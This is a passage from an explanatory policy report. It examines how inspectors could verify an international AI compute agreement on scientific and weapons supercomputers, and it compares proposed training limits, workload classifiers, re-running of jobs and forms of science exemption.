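Inspectors would get about 40 alarms, and three out of four would be false. The Perlmutter supercomputer's GPUs ran 75,703 jobs in one month, so the same rate of false alarms per job could produce around 2,300 a month there.

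The rates apply to 30-second windows, but this example applies them to whole jobs. A ten-hour job with no training contains 1,200 windows, and at 3.06% about 37 of them would raise a false alarm. Inspectors could instead raise an alarm only if, say, more than half of a job's windows looked like training. If the errors are scattered at random, this would remove nearly all the false alarms.

But the errors may not be random. If the classifier mistakes a particular code for training, it may do so in almost every window, in which case watching for longer won't help. In the extreme case, 3% of jobs would look like training from start to finish, and the centre would be back to 30 false alarms. The June study doesn't report how its errors were distributed among the scientific runs.

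Kimpson and colleagues did combine their five-minute windows into one decision per run. Over a simulated day, their test raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 runs without the main training job, or 0.15%. At that rate, the 990 innocent jobs would cause one or two false alarms. But those 2,000 runs consisted mainly of inference, so the rate at a scientific centre could be much higher.

How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on what an inspector must do to resolve them. Thirty in 1,000 jobs may be tolerable if the inspector can settle each one by asking to see the job's records, but even a few could be too many if each requires access to a secret program.

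### Checking declared work

Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by requiring operators to declare every job. They would then only need to check whether a chip is doing what the operator declared.

Kimpson tested this idea with a small neural network and 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings from one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work (inference and idling), yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

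An alarm from this detector means the work was undeclared, whether or not it was AI. In Kimpson's test, undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the rules.

A scientific centre would find it hard to record everything it might legitimately run. When Kimpson left one kind of inference out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it as undeclared. In another test, the detector had only a few minutes of recordings from one day, and it flagged 29% of the same work on other days. An AI company that serves a few models could perhaps keep its recordings complete, but a university centre has many users who change their programs and inputs all the time. It would have to make new recordings constantly or accept frequent alarms.

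Inspectors could also add up the declared work and see whether it accounts for all the time that the chips were running. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version,

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × share of the peak used)

Inspectors would assume that declared work reaches a high share of peak performance, so that an operator couldn't run it more efficiently than they expected and use the spare time for something else. This assumption suits large neural networks, which often reach 30% to 50% of the peak, but it would make a memory-bound simulation look suspicious.

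For example, suppose a laboratory runs a climate code on 1,000 chips for 100 hours, or 100,000 chip-hours, at 4% of their peak. If the inspectors assume 40%, the declared operations account for only 10,000 chip-hours. On H200s, the unexplained 90,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 1.3 × 10^23 operations of AI training, well above the lowest proposed threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, but a memory-bound program can't reach 40% however well its developers write it.

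### What re-running a job adds

Re-running part of a job on a computer that the inspectors trust would solve this problem, because they could measure how long the program really takes. It would also confirm that the declared program produces the declared results. Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat everything. If they choose k records at random and a fraction p of all records is false, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

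According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

Operators must not be able to change their records once they know which ones the inspectors have chosen. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that intercepts all data entering and leaving a data centre and calculates a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask for a record, its hash must match the one they hold. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the traffic comes mainly from language models answering customers, and leave the re-running to others.

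Long simulations normally save their state at regular intervals, so inspectors could re-run the program from one saved state and check that it reaches the next. The two results may not match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and in a chaotic system these differences grow. Inspectors would have to re-run short segments and decide how much disagreement to allow.

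Size is another obstacle. Simulation work that takes one minute on 32,768 accelerators would take at least 33 minutes on 1,000 of the same chips. A program that fills the larger machine's memory won't fit on the smaller one.

Re-running a program also gives inspectors its training data, which they would need to classify a network like ORBIT. For a science exemption, this is the main advantage of re-running over outside signals, but it requires the operator to hand over the program and its data.

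### Classified programs

A weapons laboratory is unlikely to let inspectors re-run part of a stockpile simulation. The inspectors would need the code, the properties of the materials and a saved state that describes a warhead mid-explosion, all of which are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets.

Baker and colleagues address a similar problem with commercial secrets. They propose a small cluster that both sides physically secure, which runs the check and shows inspectors only the result. To check weapons codes this way, the United States would have to load warhead data onto a computer that a rival had helped secure, which would be much riskier than loading a company's language model.

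If the program is hidden from the inspectors, the re-run could show them that it turned one secret file into another, but they would have to take the laboratory's word that it simulates weapons. Kimpson compares this problem to warhead verification, in which inspectors compare a warhead with a reference item, or template, and the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

Even outside signals could reveal more than a weapons laboratory would accept. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research by others that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. No comparable result for a weapons code is public, but a laboratory could reasonably object to a probe that records the current in each chip millions of times per second. A meter for the whole building would be easier to accept because it mixes the signals of thousands of chips.

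Inspectors could use such a meter to calculate the maximum amount of hidden computing possible, without identifying any program. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives such an upper bound from a power recording. The bound could be very loose for a machine like El Capitan, because its benchmark speed is about a thousand times higher for mixed-precision work than for memory-bound simulation. Their power draw would probably differ too, but by far less than a thousandfold. Kimpson reports that the bound becomes much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work, but this is the access that a weapons laboratory has most reason to refuse.

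## 2023 to 2026: proposals for compute agreements and ways to exempt science

Most proposals for a compute agreement target companies that train large AI models. They also affect scientific supercomputers, mainly because those machines contain the same kinds of chips. The proposals differ in which machines they would cover.

### What the proposals cover

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit published an early technical proposal, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model. Under this approach, as described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, data centre owners would keep a full record of each training run, including saved copies of the weights, so that inspectors could re-run small parts of it. For a simulation, saved states would have to replace the weights.

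The same report proposes first excluding computers that can't support a large training run. It uses the US export-control definition of an AI chip, which leaves out most CPUs and most GPUs not meant for data centres. Inspectors would then have to distinguish AI from other work on the remaining chips by reading the code, re-running it or measuring the chips' activity.

Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, which excludes most scientific clusters but not Frontier or El Capitan. They list several ways to handle non-AI work on AI chips. The owner could move the work to CPUs or do the same task with a neural network, which inspectors could check like any other. Inspectors could also develop a way to check the original program by re-running it, classify it from its code or data traffic, or look at it directly if it isn't sensitive. The neural-network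 option would push a climate centre from SCREAM towards an emulator like STRATA, whose realistic runs last only a day.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that inspectors can't tell what a computer is used for by looking at the building and hardware, because computation "tends to be universal and fungible". They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that an agreement may have to cover it. They still think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort.

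Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and estimate that a hidden data centre becomes too hard to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Their analysis excludes CPUs and consumer GPUs, so it doesn't cover LineShine, even though its estimated capacity is 11,000 H100-equivalents.

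### A draft that covers every supercomputer

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. Only training counts towards these limits, so they would not apply to simulations, however long they ran.

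The rules on chips are much broader. They apply to any cluster with more speed or accelerator memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the draft's examples include "every supercomputer". El Capitan exceeds the speed limit nearly 2,900 times, Frontier about 900 times and LineShine about 700 times. Three nodes of El Capitan or Frontier would exceed the memory limit.

The owner of such a cluster would have 120 days to declare it. Moving a chip would require two weeks' notice and approval, and a broken or retired chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Inspectors on site would continuously monitor how the chips were used. If they could not rule out prohibited use, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Owners would also be expected to try to keep AI chips apart from other computer hardware. This is impossible in El Capitan, where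 each chip contains both a CPU and a GPU, but Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the separation isn't strictly necessary.

The articles on training and chips contain no general exemption for science, but the draft encourages research on specific applications, including climate modelling and materials science. The coalition's technical body could also approve training above 10^24 operations for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considered safe, although the United States and China could each veto an approval.

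A separate restriction on designing faster or more efficient AI chips might hurt science more. Depending on how the coalition defined an AI chip, the restriction could cover the MI430X that Oak Ridge wants for Discovery and the GPUs that Nvidia is developing for Japan's FugakuNEXT. Climate researchers could continue their work, but they would have to use today's chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in three other proposals: *Building the Pause Button*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

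| Proposal | Training: monitoring or licence above | Training: ban above | Machine: monitoring or licence above, operations per second | Machine: ban above, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10^25 | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^17 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^18 | 10^20 |

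The limits on machines could affect science more than the limits on training. In 16-bit formats, El Capitan has a peak of 4.5 × 10^19 operations per second, Frontier 1.4 × 10^19 and LineShine an estimated 1.1 × 10^19. If a ban with a threshold of 10^19 applied to every computer, whatever it was running, all three would be illegal. If the limits were applied to double-precision HPL speeds instead, all three would be legal but would need a licence.

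### Six forms of exemption

A drafter could base an exemption for science on at least six criteria. The table shows how each would apply to the three machines.

| The exemption depends on | Frontier | El Capitan | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution or site | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| Chips that can't train large models | not exempt | not exempt | exempt if CPUs don't count |
| Number format | exempt if its owner disables the AI formats | the same | the same |
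| Declared and checked work | most work could qualify | open science could qualify, weapons work could not | depends on access for inspectors |
| Purpose of the model | weather networks exempt, language models not | inspectors can't judge classified models | network for forces between atoms exempt |
| Size, with a training ban at 10^26 | somewhat too large | far too large | slightly too large |

### Institutions and sites

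The simplest rule would exempt the computers of listed laboratories and universities. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine any chips or programs, so secrets would be safe.

A laboratory listed as exempt can buy any hardware it likes, so a government could evade the agreement by moving its AI programme there. Argonne's planned Solstice machine, for example, would have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, with the 16-bit capacity of almost 230,000 H100s. At 35% of its peak, it could do 10^26 operations in about 15 days.

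Drafters could instead exempt individual machines, each with a fixed number of chips, and end the exemption if the owner added chips or changed the machine's use. Inspectors could count the chips to limit the size of the exemption, but they would depend on the owner to report a change of use, such as El Capitan's move from open science to weapons work.

### Chips designed to be exempt

In 2024 a RAND team led by Gabriel Kulp studied how to design chips that the US government could safely exempt from export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two of the ideas. With offline licensing, a chip works for a set time or a set amount of computing, then stops until a regulator renews its licence. With fixed sets, a chip can exchange data quickly with a small group of other chips but only slowly with the rest.

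Fixed sets could suit some simulations well. If SCREAM ran on 256 groups of 128 chips, the same total number of chips it used on Frontier, each group would simulate a patch of the atmosphere about 470 grid columns wide and send its neighbours only the values along the edges. With ten FP64 variables at each point, each group would send about 19 million bytes per exchange, or about 6 billion bytes per second at 300 exchanges per second.

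Training a language model with a trillion weights needs much more bandwidth. If each group trains its own copy, it must share 2 trillion bytes of 16-bit gradients at every update, or 200 billion bytes per second if it updates every ten seconds. A limit between these two rates would allow the climate model and block ordinary training. It would also slow simulations that rely on large Fourier transforms, because every chip has to exchange data with many others.

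The limit would also fail if developers learned to train with fewer exchanges. A group that shared its results after every hundred updates would send only 2 billion bytes per second, less than the climate model. The three weapons laboratories already use such a method for their language model, Chandler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges the problem but considers bandwidth limits one of the best near-term options, because inspectors could check them with cameras and suitable network equipment, without seeing any code. A single group of 128 El Capitan chips would need about nine months to do 10^24 operations, so the limit would at least force an evader to use less familiar training methods.

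An exemption for existing chips would have to be based on chip type. Excluding CPUs would exempt LineShine, even though it has already trained a large scientific network. Scher and colleagues avoid this loophole by including hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, and by measuring a cluster's capacity. Exempting chips that can only run finished networks wouldn't help most scientists, because those chips can't run ordinary simulations.

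### Disabling the AI formats

Emulation makes a program's number format an unreliable sign of what the program is doing, but an agreement could also restrict which formats a chip can use. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors limit precision to separate AI from other work. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include restrictions on speed or precision.

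If Livermore disabled every format in El Capitan except FP64, it would delay a prohibited training run by days but not prevent it, because neural networks can train in FP64. At 35% of the FP64 peak of its matrix units, El Capitan would take about six days to do 10^24 operations, compared with 18 hours in BF16. Frontier would take nine days in FP64, and LineShine twelve.

This kind of restriction would work far better on chips that have little FP64. A cluster of 100,000 B300s, more than twice as many chips as El Capitan has, would need about nine months in FP64. The chips that scientists prefer are fast in FP64, so the restriction affects them least.

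Limiting a supercomputer to FP64 would also harm science. Frontier could no longer run mixed-precision solvers efficiently, and LineShine's network for the forces between atoms needs FP32. The restriction might still be worthwhile under a ban at 10^26 operations, which El Capitan would take about 19 months to reach in FP64. Inspectors would need to be sure that the laboratory couldn't turn the other formats back on, but Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for remote controls of this kind.

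### Declared and checked work

A laboratory could declare what its machine is running and let inspectors check. Of the six exemptions, only this one covers simulation directly, but it requires the most access for inspectors.

There would be few enough large jobs for inspectors to check each one. At 35% of its 16-bit peak, a Frontier accelerator would take about 20,700 hours to do 10^22 operations. A job would therefore need at least 860 accelerators to reach that level in a day, and Frontier could run at most 43 such jobs a day. El Capitan could run at most about 137. Inspectors could examine the code for each large job, or ask for enough data to re-run part of it.

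An evader could split a training run into smaller jobs, saving the weights after each one. Harack and colleagues suggest checking small jobs at random. A run of 10^24 operations split into jobs of fewer than 10^22 would need more than 100 of them. If inspectors checked 5% of all small jobs and could always recognise training, they would have at least a 99.4% chance of finding one of the evader's jobs. At a centre as busy as Perlmutter, 5% of jobs would mean almost 3,800 checks a month, so inspectors would have to concentrate on jobs big enough to be a significant part of a training run.

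Much of Frontier's work could pass such checks, because its users publish their results and many could show their code. LineShine might qualify on the same terms, but its owner would have to admit foreign inspectors, possibly from the United States, which put it on the Entity List. The United States could make access to Frontier conditional on access to LineShine.

Scientists often change their programs, and each change may require another inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could read the code once, record the chips' power use and other measurements while it runs, and return only if later measurements differ. That could work for a climate centre that runs one model for months.

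### The purpose of a model

Another exemption would allow large training runs for scientific models while restricting those for general-purpose models. It would not cover simulations, but a rule that counts only training wouldn't restrict them anyway.

ORBIT, the weather network trained on Frontier, took about 5 × 10^21 operations, so it wouldn't need approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The LineShine network took about 4 × 10^22 operations for each pass through its data and would fall in the monitored range. Its developers would have to hand over all their code and give inspectors access to the 473 million arrangements of atoms in the training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the network could use only techniques on an approved list.

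This access would make the exemption hard to abuse, since atomic structures look nothing like the text used to train a chatbot. But a model built for science can still be harmful, which is why the US executive order of 2023 set a stricter threshold for biological models. The exemption would therefore have to list permitted subjects instead of covering all of science.

Language models trained to help scientists are harder to classify. A model trained on physics papers and computer code could also write software for an AI company. The draft permits applied research only if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", which would probably exclude such a model. Many researchers in the Genesis Mission, the US programme to speed up science with AI, would presumably object, but a broader exemption would allow the models that the agreement was meant to restrict.

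Training methods developed for an exempt model can also be used to train a restricted one, as ORBIT's could. The approved list would let inspectors reject such new methods in any run above 10^22 operations, but ORBIT's training took fewer.

### A size limit

An agreement could leave small machines alone, whatever they run. The largest cluster that can't complete a prohibited training run within a given time has

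number of chips = training threshold / (time × peak speed per chip × share of the peak used)

If H100s run for a year at 35% of their 16-bit peak, the limit is about 90 chips for a ban at 10^24 operations, 900 for 10^25 and 9,000 for 10^26. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips because 16 H100s, running in FP8 at half their peak, would need two years to do 10^24 operations.

A limit of 9,000 H100-equivalents would exempt most university clusters and Tuolumne, Livermore's smaller relative of El Capitan. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres become hard to find at about that size, so the exemption would give up little that inspectors could detect by satellite. Frontier, at about 14,600, would be too large. A limit of 90 would do little for simulation centres, since even the climate emulator STRATA ran on 512 H100s.

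Several exempt clusters could train one model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and describes an extra cost of 30% as affordable for a government determined to cheat. The draft treaty would count clusters as one if they ran a job together, but inspectors would have to discover the shared job.

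Better training methods would also weaken the limit. They have been reducing the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for four years, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 81, from 9,000 chips to about 110, to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training methods partly for this reason. Without such restrictions, a size limit could protect university science for a few years, but drafters would have to keep lowering it.

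### Weapons laboratories and nuclear safeguards

None of these exemptions works well for classified machines such as El Capitan, whose programs the United States is unlikely to show to foreign inspectors. If inspectors couldn't verify how El Capitan was being used, the draft's ordinary rule would require Livermore to turn it off.

Scher and colleagues would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less physical access. They acknowledge that armed forces may not want any monitoring, but they would still require evidence that the machines weren't doing dangerous AI work. They also warn that other countries might regard special treatment as unfair. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive military sites, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but Livermore and Los Alamos already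 have such hardware.

Nuclear safeguards, the inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), offer three precedents. The first is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons. It lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the agreement doesn't prohibit, such as submarine fuel. The country must promise not to make explosives with the material and must tell the IAEA how much it has withdrawn. The IAEA agrees to the timing and reporting but doesn't approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Brazil and Australia have both begun talks with the IAEA about submarine fuel.

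A similar clause could let the United States withdraw El Capitan from inspection if it reported the number of chips and promised not to train large models on them. But uranium in a submarine reactor takes time and effort to divert, and inspectors can measure what remains when it comes back. El Capitan could switch from simulation to training within minutes and back a day later with all its chips in place, so counting them would not reveal the training.

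The second precedent is the voluntary offer, in which each of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has agreed to let the IAEA inspect some civilian facilities. The US offer excludes activities of direct national security significance. The United States could likewise open Frontier to inspectors and keep El Capitan closed. This would show some willingness to share the burden of inspection, but inspectors still couldn't check whether El Capitan was being used for banned training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid these five countries to have nuclear weapons, so an uninspected weapons plant isn't a violation. A compute agreement would presumably ban the same training in every country, and a closed laboratory would be an obvious place to break the ban.

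Managed access, the third precedent, lets a country protect secrets during an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country may cover equipment and log off computers. These measures suit chemical inspections but not inspections meant to find out what a computer is doing, although inspectors could still count chips and trace cables. Harack and colleagues think a person walking through a data centre is very unlikely to learn sensitive information from what they see.

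### Counting, sealing or leaving out classified machines

One option is to count classified machines within a national total. Baker and colleagues note that limiting how much computing power a country owns doesn't require checking how that power is used. Inspectors need only verify the declared chips and look for hidden ones, so a weapons laboratory could keep its software secret. If each side could have 100,000 H100-equivalents, El Capitan would take up almost half the American share, and every chip the weapons programme bought would leave less for other American users.

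This would provide much safety only if the total were low, because inspectors would have to assume that any classified machine might be training AI. China would also have to declare its weapons computers. That would reveal more about China's programme than about the American one, because Livermore publishes El Capitan's chip count, while several of China's fastest machines have never appeared in official results.

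Another option is to seal the machine off. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors spent years outside former missile factories, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles as they left, without entering the factories themselves. Model weights would be harder to detect than missiles because they are easy to carry. A trillion weights in a 16-bit format take up 2 trillion bytes, which fit on a portable drive. OpenAI staff carried the weights of o3 into Los Alamos in briefcases, and someone could carry a new model out the same way. A government could also use the model inside the laboratory without taking it out.

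A better seal would limit what the machine can do. Inspectors could use managed access to confirm that El Capitan's chips were divided into 360 groups of 128, with slow connections between groups. Simulations that mostly exchange data between neighbouring cells might still run well. Some weapons calculations need fast communication across the whole machine, though, so Livermore would have to accept slower results in exchange for keeping its programs secret. An evader could still reduce the effect of the slow connections by exchanging results less often, so this seal would work best with a low national total.

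Harack and colleagues hope for a less intrusive system, in which armed forces prove that they are following the rules without revealing anything else, even where their computers are. This would require verification hardware that both sides trust, which could take years to develop.

The last option is to exempt classified machines from the agreement, on the grounds that the largest commercial clusters have about 20 times El Capitan's capacity. El Capitan would need about two years of uninterrupted training to reach 10^27 operations, the level at which Miotti and Aguirre propose a ban. An exemption would also help politically, since weapons laboratories might otherwise oppose the whole agreement to keep inspectors away.

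This argument fails under a ban at 10^24 operations with inspectors monitoring the commercial clusters, but an agreement could postpone the problem by covering the largest machines first. Scher and colleagues suggest one possible schedule, which would cover data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. El Capitan, with about 46,000, would be in the second group, so the United States would have at most 40 days before it had to accept some form of control over the machine.
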